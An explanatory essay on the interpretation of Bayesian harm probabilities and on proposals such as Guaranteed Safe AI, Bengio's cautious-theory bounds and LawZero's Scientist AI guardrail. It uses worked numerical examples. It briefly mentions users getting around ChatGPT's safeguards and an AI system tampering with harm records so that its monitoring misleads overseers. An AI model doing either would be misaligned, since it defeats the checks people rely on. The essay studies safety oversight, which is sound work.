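# Whose degree of belief is a machine-computed probability of harm?

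## What does it mean for a probability of harm to be someone's belief?

A harm probability is the probability that a defined harmful outcome, such as a fatal accident, occurs in a given period or after a given action. Some proposals for safe AI would have a machine compute this probability by Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as data come in, and would let a system run only if the probability stays under a limit. People who use Bayesian methods usually take a probability to be a degree of belief, which is how strongly someone believes a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. A degree of belief must belong to some person, group or system, and it is unclear whose belief a machine-computed probability would be.

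Mathematically, a probability function measures the sizes of sets so that the whole comes to 1, but this measure can mean quite different things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014). On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which a kind of event happens, such as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. On the physical-chance reading, it is a tendency in the set-up, which includes the coin and the way someone tosses it. On the belief reading, it measures someone's confidence. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition), Savage compared the disagreement over these readings to the Tower of Babel, but was gratified that almost everyone agreed on the mathematics.

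The frequency reading fits badly when the probability is of harm from one particular system in one particular year. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 1 or 0, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* adds that many events, such as a given presidential election, cannot be repeated. Yet people bet on elections, which *On rereading Savage* (2021) takes to mean that they have probabilities for one-off events that are not long-run frequencies and may differ from person to person.

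### Belief as a price

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed the view of probability as degree of belief in the late 1920s. De Finetti published first, in 1930, and Ramsey's paper came out in 1931, after his early death. Gillies concludes in *The subjective theory* that Ramsey never heard of de Finetti.

De Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event through a bet. The person must name a single price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. That price is the probability of the event "according to the individual considered". For example, suppose a ticket pays £1 million if a system causes serious harm within a year. Someone who puts the chance of that harm at 3 in a million would price the ticket at £3, while someone who puts it at 12 in a million would price it at £12.

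Prices alone don't restrict what someone can believe. The usual argument for a restriction is the Dutch book argument, which shows that some combinations of prices guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks that a plant may have a fire or a flood this year but not both, and prices a ticket on fire at 0.3, a ticket on flood at 0.4 and a ticket on "fire or flood" at 0.6. A bettor can sell this person the two separate tickets for 0.7 in total and buy the combined one for 0.6. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.1 whatever happens. Prices that obey the laws of probability can't be exploited this way, so defenders of the argument conclude that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey those laws too.

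The constraint is weak because it only ties a person's prices to each other. It doesn't determine whether £3 or £12 is the better price for the harm ticket. If one party prices it at £3 and another at £12, a bettor can make £9 by buying from the first and selling to the second, but neither party has accepted a sure loss. Savage's definition of what he called the personalistic view allows two reasonable people with the same evidence to have different degrees of confidence in the same claim.

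Bets on disasters also have a trouble of their own. Around the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recalls. The winner of such a bet has no use for the money. One repair is to ask only which price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would ever trade at it. Ramsey had a more thorough one, which was to treat every decision as a kind of bet and to measure the prizes by how much the person values them. Say that someone has no preference between a sure outcome A and a gamble that gives B if a claim X is true and C if it is false. Writing u for the value the person places on an outcome, their degree of belief in X is then

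P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If B is worth 100, C is worth 0 and A is worth 25, the degree of belief in X is 0.25. Savage later showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency rules, those preferences determine a unique set of probabilities.

Ramsey at first gave degrees of belief a psychological reading, but his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced it with a condition of consistency, on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). On this later reading, holding a degree of belief seems to require consistent choices but no inner feeling of confidence. The holder might not be a single human being. Savage remarked that families, corporations and nations sometimes behave like individuals, and he was content to let the word "person" include them.

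De Finetti drew the most radical conclusion, that probability does not exist outside people's uncertainty. He wrote "probability does not exist" in capital letters in the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints with comments. Berkovitz points out in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti also did not think personal probabilities are guesses at objective ones. If de Finetti was right, the £3 and the £12 are two people's opinions rather than rival estimates of a hidden true price, and quoting either without saying whose it is leaves out part of what it means.

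### How data change a belief

Bayesian inference starts from a set of rival theories. The prior consists of the probabilities given to the theories before the data come in. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that the theory gives to the data that in fact came in. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the probabilities of the theories afterwards:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data).

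The vertical bar means "given". Dividing by P(data), which is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the theories, makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, gives a good example of how much the prior can matter. Joan claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Harry claims he can foresee the flips of a fair coin. Each gets nine out of ten right, and a standard statistical analysis would treat the two results identically. Goldstein would be fairly convinced by Joan and not at all by Harry, because he already thought foresight far less probable than a fine sense of taste. For years he used the example in teaching and assumed the contrast was obvious, until he noticed that some of his students found Harry's powers perfectly believable.

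The same arithmetic yields a harm probability. The figures that follow are made up. Three theories are in play about a new system:

- the low theory puts its yearly chance of serious harm at 0.1 in a million;
- the middle theory puts it at 10 in a million;
- the high theory puts it at 1,000 in a million.

The developers give these theories priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. They then test the system, and the results have a likelihood of 0.5 under both the low and middle theories and 0.1 under the high theory.

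Prior times likelihood comes to 0.45 for the low theory, 0.045 for the middle theory and 0.001 for the high theory, which sum to 0.496. Dividing each by that sum gives posteriors of about 0.907, 0.091 and 0.002. The machine then multiplies each theory's rate of harm by its posterior probability and adds the results to get a single probability of harm. The low theory contributes 0.09 in a million, the middle theory 0.91 and the high theory 2.0, for a total of about 3.0 in a million.

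A certifier, the body that decides whether the system may run, could use the same tests and likelihoods but start from priors of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. It would then calculate a probability of harm of about 12.1 in a million.

| | Likelihood | Developers' prior | Developers' posterior | Certifier's prior | Certifier's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low theory (0.1 in a million) | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.907 | 0.80 | 0.833 |
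| Middle theory (10 in a million) | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.15 | 0.156 |
| High theory (1,000 in a million) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Averaged harm probability, per million | | 11.0 | 3.0 | 51.6 | 12.1 |

If the rules set a limit of 10 in a million, the system passes under the developers' prior but fails under the certifier's.

The two parties accept the same test results and likelihoods, and both think the low theory is by far the most probable. They disagree about the high theory, which both consider very improbable. After the tests, the developers give it a probability of about 0.2 percent and the certifier about 1 percent, but it accounts for two thirds of the developers' probability of harm and more than five sixths of the certifier's. If the developers had given it 4.4 percent before the tests instead of 1 percent, and kept the other two theories in the same proportion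 to each other, their probability of harm would have exceeded the limit. Few people could say confidently whether their belief in a remote possibility is closer to 1 percent or 4 percent.

More testing would narrow the gap. If a second, independent round came out like the first, the developers' number would drop to about 1.4 in a million and the certifier's to about 3.8 in a million, and the system would pass by either number. Goldstein suggests calling a scientific case proven when the evidence should convince anyone who starts from a reasonable prior. The example falls short of that standard after one round of tests, but someone still has to decide whether to switch the system on.

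The likelihoods involve judgement as well as the prior, because they depend on how somebody wrote the theories down. Goldstein counts them as subjective too. The parties in this example happen to share the same likelihoods, which makes it simpler than most real disputes.

### What "whose probability?" can ask

If one of the three theories is true, the system's physical chance of causing harm in a year is 0.1, 10 or 1,000 in a million. The developers' figure of 3.0 in a million is an average that matches none of these. It would be a frequency if the system came from a large population of systems in which the three kinds occurred in the posterior proportions, but a new design has no such population. The figure is therefore most naturally read as a degree of belief, which again raises the question of whose belief it is.

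Unlike the priors in the example, real priors often aren't identified as a particular person's. Goldstein, who defends the belief reading, concedes that people find it hard to state detailed priors that match what they think, and so fall back on artificial, conventional ones. The result then bears only a limited relation to anyone's judgement. Gelman, Robert and Rousseau (2010), in *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, accept that one can view Bayesian probabilities as personal but deny that one must. They think that a posterior in general measures "personal uncertainty" only if "personal" is used so broadly that it means nothing. Outside statistics, Parker (2010), in *Whose Probabilities?*, raised the same question about the predictions that climate scientists derive from running several climate models side by side.

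A machine-computed probability of harm might be the degree of belief of one of four candidates, or of nobody. It might belong to the developers, who chose the theories and perhaps the prior, or to the machine, which did the calculation and may act on the result. It might belong to a certifying institution, which may adopt the number as its own when it grants or refuses permission. It might also belong to what philosophers call an ideally rational agent, an imaginary reasoner who believes exactly what the evidence warrants, even if no actual person shares that degree of belief. If it is nobody's, it might be the output of a calculation from stated assumptions, or a measure of how far the evidence supports a claim regardless of what anyone thinks.

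Which candidate looks best depends on whether "Whose probability?" means who believes the number, who should act on it, or who is responsible if it proves wrong. One party may fill all three roles, as when a gambler bets their own money on their own hunch. In the example, the developers may sincerely believe 3.0 in a million while the law requires the certifier to decide, and no one's degree of belief determines whether either must pay for an accident.

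A British murder trial shows that the three can be separate. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician, told the court that there was a one in 73 million chance of two cot deaths in a family like that of the accused, whose two baby sons had died. Somebody had apparently reached the figure by squaring a chance of roughly one in 8,500 for a single death, which is valid only if the two deaths are independent. The jurors had to decide what to do with the number, and they wrongly convicted the mother. Meadow later explained, in testimony that Goldstein quotes from a newspaper, that he had taken the statistic from a study by experts he respected and "wasn't pretending to be a statistician". The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, held Meadow answerable for the figure and in 2005 ordered that he be struck off the medical register, a ruling that the High Court later overturned. The Council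 did not have to decide whether anyone had ever believed the figure, in the sense of being ready to bet at those odds.

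## Who decides what when a machine computes a bound on harm?

The proposal to have a machine permit or block an AI system's actions based on their probability of harm took its present form in two papers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) laid out a general framework, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) worked out the mathematics for one part of it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, co-wrote both.

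### A guarantee relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't show a powerful AI system to be safe, because testers may miss the inputs that make it misbehave. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and to back a claim of safety with a number and an argument for that number.

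Their framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave, including how they respond to its actions. It can be a single description or a set of them with probabilities attached. The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system, or one of its actions, meets the specification relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a book of driving rules, and the world model would cover other road users, road layout and the weather. Monitors in the car would check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system would take over if they didn't.

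The guarantee depends on how good the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no number, to level 10, which gives a sound bound on the probability of failure and a proof short enough for people to check. Even a level 10 proof covers only the surroundings the model describes. If nobody put ice into the model of the roads, the proof doesn't apply to icy roads.

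They give a simple example of how to allow for this. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps, and people have reason to think the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they should believe that the system will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and there are 100 steps, this is about 0.90. The proof doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to judge how far to trust the model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

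### The cautious theory

In the version that Bengio and colleagues studied, the world model is a set of theories with a posterior over them, and harm is either 1 or 0. Before each action, the verifier compares a harm probability with a limit. Ideally it would use the harm probability under the true theory. Nobody knows which theory is true, so Bengio and colleagues looked for an upper bound on that probability that could be calculated without knowing.

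They introduce the idea with a committee of "wise" humans. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' harm probabilities amounts to a vote, which can go badly if the member who is right is in the minority. The highest harm probability on the committee is a safer choice, because the correct figure can't be above it. Real theories aren't equally plausible, though, and a large enough committee would always include someone with a far-fetched theory of disaster. The paper therefore corrects for plausibility by choosing what it calls a cautious theory:

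cautious theory = the theory with the largest value of P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory).

The verifier then compares the limit with P(harm | cautious theory). The posterior helps select the theory but doesn't reduce this probability.

In the three-theory example, these products are 0.09, 0.91 and 2.0 in a million, the same amounts that the theories contributed to the developers' average. The cautious rule selects the theory with the largest product, which is the high theory, and returns its harm probability of 1,000 in a million. The system fails by a factor of 100, although the developers give the high theory a probability of only 0.2 percent.

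With the certifier's prior, the products are 0.08, 1.6 and 10.4 in a million, so the rule again selects the high theory and returns 1,000 in a million. The two parties' averages fell on opposite sides of the limit, but the cautious rule gives both parties the same number and verdict.

The number that the verifier compares with the limit is not the averaged belief of either party, or of anyone else who holds one of their posteriors. Developers who priced the harm ticket by their posterior would pay £3 for it, and only someone certain of the high theory would price it at £1,000.

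### When the bound holds

The first result covers independent data, where observations come from the same source and don't influence each other. It holds if the theories are distinct, there are at most countably many of them, and the true one is in the set with a prior above zero. As the data accumulate, the posterior converges on the true theory, which eventually becomes the most probable and stays so.

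By construction, the cautious theory's posterior multiplied by its harm probability is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. If the true theory has the largest posterior, the cautious theory's harm probability must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's, which gives the bound.

But the result doesn't establish how much data is enough. Suppose a second round of tests came out like the first. The developers' product for the high theory would drop to 0.40 in a million, below the 0.91 for the middle theory, and their cautious number would fall from 1,000 to 10 in a million. The certifier's would stay at 1,000 until a third such round. If the high theory is true, there is a 1 percent chance of two such rounds in a row, which would leave the developers' supposed upper bound 100 times too low.

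Data from an AI system that acts in the world usually aren't independent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes later. The true theory may then never become the most probable one. But for any δ between 0 and 1, the true theory's posterior has at least a 1 − δ probability of never falling below δ times its prior. If the high theory is true and its prior is 0.01, setting δ to 0.05 gives at least a 95 percent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. On average this price never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20.

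They derive two bounds from this. The weaker one is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. If δ is 0.05 and the high theory is true, the developers' numbers give a bound of about 4,000 in a million, four times what even the high theory predicts. In other cases the bound can exceed 1, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability.

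The stronger bound uses a shortlist of theories. Someone chooses a fraction α and ranks the theories by their posteriors. A theory makes the shortlist if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory on the shortlist, and it holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory.

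The choice of α matters enormously in the three-theory example. From the same developers' posterior, the shortlist gives

- 1,000 in a million if α is at most about 0.002;
- 10 in a million if α is between about 0.002 and 0.09;
- 0.1 in a million if α is higher than that.

The developers would need an α below 0.0005, which is 0.05 times their smallest prior, to be covered at 95 percent whichever theory is true. If there are infinitely many theories, there is no smallest positive prior, so whoever sets α has to decide how improbable a theory must be before they accept having no protection if it is true.

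All of these bounds fail if the true theory has a prior of zero, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by the prior and no data can then raise the theory's probability above zero. They also fail if the model is misspecified and leaves out the true theory. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the data.

### The exploding bandit

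Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each present or absent, and the player can see which. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average payout is the number of paying features it has. The machine explodes and ends the game if a single payout exceeds a threshold, which the experimenters set near the average payout expected from the best arm. The arms that pay the most on average are therefore also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls.

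The simulated player starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates them after each pull. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. Over 10,000 games, the researchers compared four ways of making that estimate:

| Guardrail | Number compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Harm probability averaged over the posterior | No explosions at low limits, frequent explosions at higher ones |
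| Cautious theory | Harm probability under the cautious theory | Very conservative, like the shortlist with a small α |
| Shortlist | Highest harm probability on the shortlist | With α near 0, few explosions and little reward; with α near 1, frequent explosions |
| "Cheating" | Harm probability under the true hidden list | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |

Even perfect knowledge didn't prevent explosions at a limit of 0.1, because if each of 25 pulls has a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one is about 93 percent. At intermediate values of α, the shortlist performed about as well as the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. At large values, it usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true explosion probability of 50 percent.

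The guarantee was of little help at most settings. Each hidden list had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so the shortlist bound provides no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001.

The experiment also suited Bayesian inference in a way that a new AI system won't. The experimenters picked the hidden list at random, with equal chances for every list, and gave the player those same chances as its prior. The averaged harm probability was therefore also a frequency over many games, so anyone who knew the set-up should have believed it.

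### Where the work stands in 2026

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability that a statement is true without having goals of its own. The design separates records of the form "X is true" from those of the form "someone claimed X", so that the system can learn from human writing without assuming it is true.

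Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the current mathematical case for the design. The system's core is the Predictor, a program trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm with and without its release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so a rise from 1 to 3 in a million counts about as much as a rise from 1 to 3 percent.) In an illustration from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a recipe will yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the recipe works and a 30 percent chance that releasing this estimate leads to harm, so the system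 withholds the estimate.

This guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability, which averages over theories rather than relying on the cautious one. The designers allow for errors by choosing a conservative threshold. Someone who held that posterior could believe both harm probabilities in the comparison, but not the 1,000 in a million.

The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the product of the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar error score and the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues concede that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also defines danger relative to the posterior rather than the truth, so it does not establish whether the posterior reflects the hazards that exist.

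Much of the system still has to be built. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved away from the original plan for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple started the programme partly to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that check its outputs against mathematical guarantees. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, judges in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that a timely international consensus has become less likely. Ammann also reports that the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools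 for writing and checking proofs. Its applications now start with cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects with £22 million in total. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Who makes each choice

A machine may do all the arithmetic, but people make most of the choices that determine the result.

| Choice | Who makes it | Effect in the three-theory example |
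|---|---|---|
| Theories | Designers choose the form that theories can take, and a learning program may propose particular ones | Without the high theory, the developers' average falls from 3.0 to 1.0 in a million and their cautious number from 1,000 to 10 |
| Prior | Designers, often by a convention such as favouring short theories | The average is 3.0 in a million with the developers' prior and 12.1 with the certifier's |
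| Likelihood | Whoever or whatever wrote the theory, since the likelihood follows from it | The test results have a probability of 0.1 under the high theory and 0.5 under the others |
| Data | People who run tests and select sources, with software to sort the records | A second round of tests cuts the developers' average to 1.4 in a million |
| Definition of harm | Designers, ideally after public deliberation, though a machine may have to interpret their words | Someone has to say what counts as "serious" |
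| Approximation | Engineers choose the method and the computing budget, and training determines the remaining error | None is needed for three theories |
| Rule for getting one number | Designers, who choose between an average and a bound and set α | 3.0 in a million for the average, and 0.1, 10 or 1,000 for the shortlist |
| Limit | Designers or a regulator, ideally after public deliberation | The system passes or fails at 10 in a million |

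The definition of harm and the limit reflect what people are willing to accept, not what they believe. Dalrymple and colleagues want "collective deliberation" to decide which risks are acceptable. Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm is a normative decision that humans should make, and they leave both the definition and the risk threshold to the designer. Ammann asks how the people affected by such choices can see them as legitimate, and the ARIA programme is looking for ways for groups of those people to deliberate over acceptable risks.

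Data can't always correct a poor choice of prior. The 2024 paper on the Bayesian oracle considers one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit every observation equally well, and their relative probabilities stay as the prior set them. The theories make different predictions only when the recording fails, for example because an AI system has tampered with it. The faulty records then count as evidence against the theory of actual harm. The shortlist helps because, with a small enough α, it is very likely to keep both theories until the first failure.

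### Whose belief these authors take it to be

None of these papers names a person who holds the posterior. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that "the agent maintains a belief" about the hidden list in the slot machine game. They distinguish the true posterior, which the prior and the data determine, from a system's estimate of it. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, treat the world model as a statement of the designers' assumptions, and in their example with ε they write that "we" should believe the conclusion.

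LawZero's descriptions of Scientist AI vary too. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio speaks of a system that tries to "report its beliefs honestly". In the accompanying paper, honesty means that the prior, the set of models and the data fix the Predictor's answers, and that the consequences of giving an answer don't influence them. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. LawZero also says that an ideal scientist, "a mind that has internalized the laws of nature", inspired the system, but says elsewhere that the Predictor isn't really a scientist and is more like a network of theories that people can query.

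The 2026 paper calls for a prior that is "broad and epistemically neutral", such as one that gives shorter theories more weight. Such a prior would be of the conventional kind Goldstein described, which need not match anyone's judgement.

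## Do the developers believe the number?

If a harm probability is someone's degree of belief, the developers are the most obvious candidates. In the three-theory example, they chose the theories and the prior, and the machine only did the arithmetic. If they believed those inputs, the resulting probability of 3.0 in a million would seem to be their belief too, even if none of them could have calculated it unaided.

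Goldstein describes a project with the telecoms company BT that fits this reading well. Experienced software testers know how programs tend to fail, for example by wrongly stripping leading zeroes from a number, but they can't calculate how one test result should change their confidence about all the tests they haven't run. Goldstein's group linked the general causes of failure to types of test in a network and expressed the testers' beliefs as probabilities. A computer then worked out what those beliefs implied and chose eight tests, which were together more efficient than the 233 the testing team had designed.

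Goldstein is a subjective Bayesian, a statistician who treats the probabilities in an analysis as somebody's judgements. He wants each of them to be "a well sourced statement of belief by an individual". He thinks analysts who use a conventional prior answer an easier question than the real one, such as what a visitor from another planet would conclude from the data. He accepts such a prior as a shortcut when the data are so plentiful that the choice hardly matters. In the three-theory example the choice matters a great deal, so by Goldstein's standard the 3.0 in a million is the developers' belief only if 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 were some developer's actual prior probabilities.

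### Why analysts may not believe their own inputs

Goldstein came to doubt that analysts often meet this standard. In *Posterior Belief Assessment*, Williamson and Goldstein (2015) argue that in most complex problems, neither the prior nor the likelihood represents what the analyst believes. Their example is a statistical model that estimates ocean temperature by combining measurements with a computer simulation.

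One reason is the size of the prior. A complex model needs a probability for every combination of values of its many parameters, and some of those parameters are far removed from anything an expert has observed. Oceanographers may have views about the temperature of deep water, but few will have views about the two numbers that define a distribution over how similar the simulation's errors are at neighbouring depths.

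Analysts also choose many mathematical forms for convenience. Williamson and Goldstein treated the simulation's error as an independent amount to add to its output, although they knew the sum would violate the equations of fluid motion. They assumed another term varied in the same way across all settings of the simulation, largely because this made the computing easier. For many of their choices, they could also name an equally good alternative. For example, they gave one parameter a gamma distribution, but a lognormal distribution, which has a slightly different shape, would have worked as well. Someone who believed the parameter followed a gamma distribution would have a reason to reject the lognormal.

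Williamson and Goldstein treat the prior and likelihood as a modelling language that helps an analyst arrive at a few judgements worth endorsing. They don't suppose that the analyst already holds a complete set of true beliefs that a better questionnaire could uncover.

The three-theory example is simpler than the ocean model but has a similar problem. The developers' prior gives the three theories a total probability of 1, which leaves none for a system whose yearly chance of serious harm is 50 in a million. Williamson and Goldstein object to averaging over models for this reason. On the belief reading, anyone who spreads a total probability of 1 over a set of models is certain that one of them is true, and in a complex problem the analyst already knows that none is. The developers could reply that they are only supposing that one of the theories is true, but then 3.0 in a million isn't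 their outright degree of belief.

### How well people can state their beliefs

Elicitation is statisticians' term for turning what an expert knows into probabilities. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that the field is still far from having tools that could change how people build models. No one has an accurate and efficient method that works for every model, the existing tools don't connect to the software that modellers use, and most practitioners improvise.

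The number of parameters severely limits how well people's beliefs can be turned into a prior. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) describes obtaining accurate priors over five or six parameters at once as a significant advance on earlier methods, which had managed one or two. Its method uses people's judgments about outcomes they could observe. All five doctoral students in a trial were more comfortable judging outcomes than judging the parameters of a model of human growth. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, considers methods that fit a standard family of distributions unreliable for more than four or five interdependent quantities. A neural-network world model would have millions of parameters or more.

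Even a single small probability is hard to state. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses to imagine they were taxi drivers taking a customer to Heathrow airport. Half of them first gave a journey time they were 95 percent confident of not exceeding, and the other half gave one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Each group's answers averaged about 90 minutes. In another exercise, people estimated how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7 percent when it was a single category, but a total of 10.4 percent when the form split it into two. The samples were small, and O'Hagan treats the results as suggestive.

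The developers' result depends mainly on the 1 percent they gave to the high theory, which is a small probability of this kind. If splitting a category can raise its probability by a third, the 1 percent may partly reflect how someone happened to divide up the dangerous possibilities.

Sometimes the developers may not have formed the prior themselves. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), researchers described a problem and a statistical model to ChatGPT and asked it to suggest the priors. A developer could read such a prior and come to agree with it, but could also use it without forming an opinion about it.

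### From a calculation to a belief

A developer who believes the prior and the likelihoods may still not believe 3.0 in a million once the test results are in. Before the tests, their probability of harm given good results is the price of a bet that both sides call off if the results are bad. Goldstein points out that no theorem forces their degree of belief after seeing good results to equal that earlier probability.

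A Dutch book argument supports updating by Bayes' theorem, but it covers only people who commit in advance to a rule based only on their present beliefs and the data. By the time the results arrive, the developers may have read a new paper, found a bug or thought of a fourth theory. Goldstein can't remember seeing a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that followed the textbook procedure.

He and Williamson therefore treat the Bayesian calculation as a forecast of what the analyst will come to think. Following de Finetti, they take expectation rather than probability as the basic notion. A person's expectation for an unknown quantity X is the number c they would choose if they had to pay a penalty of (X − c)². A probability is the special case where X is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone whose degree of belief is p then expects to pay

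p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is smallest when c equals p. The advantage of starting from expectation is that a person can state a handful of expectations without having to give a probability to every combination of events.

A principle called temporal sure preference connects present and future beliefs. If you are sure that at some later time you will prefer penalty A to penalty B, you should not prefer B to A now. This asks very little, because people are rarely sure what they will prefer later. But Goldstein showed that it is enough to establish that

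later belief = Bayesian answer + remainder,

where the person now expects the remainder to be zero on average, whatever the data turn out to be. For a developer who holds the prior and likelihoods, 3.0 in a million is thus a forecast, made before the tests, of what they will believe if the results are good. Their actual belief may turn out higher or lower.

### Posterior belief assessment

Williamson and Goldstein then extend the idea to analysts who don't believe their inputs. The analyst starts with the best set of modelling choices they can manage, J₀, and lists the alternatives J₁ to Jₖ that they wouldn't rule out. They run a full Bayesian analysis under each. Let y be the quantity they care about and G the list of answers that the analyses give for it. The posterior belief assessment is

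E_G[y] = E[y] + Cov[y, G] Var[G]⁻¹ (G − E[G]).

E[y] is the analyst's expectation for y before seeing the data, and G − E[G] is how far each answer departs from what the analyst expected. Cov[y, G] measures how closely each answer tracks y, and Var[G] measures how much the answers vary and how far they duplicate each other. The formula starts from E[y] and adjusts it for each surprising answer, by an amount that depends on how much that answer adds to the others.

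The main theorem is that the analyst should expect this result to be at least as close to their later belief as the answer from J₀ alone, where closeness means squared distance. The formula gives whichever weighted sum of the answers, plus a constant, the analyst expects to be closest to y. The answer from J₀ is one such sum, with a weight of 1 on J₀ and 0 on everything else, so the analyst can't expect it to be closer. Temporal sure preference implies that the gap between y and the later belief is uncorrelated with anything the analyst will know by then. So if the analyst expects one estimate to be closer to y than another, they should also expect it to be closer to their later belief.

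The analyst doesn't have to say how probable each alternative is, so the method doesn't assume that any of them is true. The method also needs the variances and covariances, which the analyst can judge directly or estimate by simulation. A simulation draws a value of y and data to go with it, runs every analysis on those data, and repeats this many times to see how the answers relate to y.

In the ocean example, y was the global mean temperature at a depth of about 1,405 metres, where the researchers pretended to have no measurements. They had 400 runs of the simulation and real measurements from four other depths. Their alternatives included simpler statistical stand-ins for the simulation and much larger allowances for its error. There were infinitely many alternatives, so they sorted them into six classes whose members they had no prior reason to tell apart, and ran 72 analyses as a sample.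 They then repeated all 72 on 13,000 made-up data sets, which took a day on 1,000 processor cores.

The original analysis gave 2.951 °C and the posterior belief assessment gave 2.921 °C. These were less than one standard deviation apart, so Williamson and Goldstein considered the original conclusion robust. They calculated that the extra analyses had reduced their uncertainty by at least 14.0 percent. Yet the original analysis, which was meant to express their best judgement, received a weight of only 0.133, while the three classes with the largest allowance for error received 1.140, 1.024 and −0.842. Williamson and Goldstein warn that the answers overlap too much for a weight to work as a simple score. Still, judging by the weights, the allowance for error seems to have mattered more than most of their other choices.

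One weakness of the simulation is that Williamson and Goldstein had no ocean expert to supply an expectation for y, so they drew its values by picking one of their own sets of modelling choices at random. They say they would rather elicit the expectation if anything depended on the result.

### Could the developers use this method?

The choice of starting expectation would matter much more in the three-theory example. Let y be the system's yearly chance of serious harm, and suppose that the developers can't rule out the certifier's prior as an alternative to their own. Suppose also that the tests could have come out in only one other way. Each analysis then has one answer for good results and one for bad, so the second analysis adds no information to the first. The assessment comes to

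- 3.0 in a million if the simulated systems follow the developers' original prior;
- 12.1 in a million if they follow the certifier's;
- about 7.5 in a million if half follow each.

More analyses won't help until the developers settle what probability of harm they expected before the tests. That probability is 11.0 in a million under one prior and 51.6 in a million under the other.

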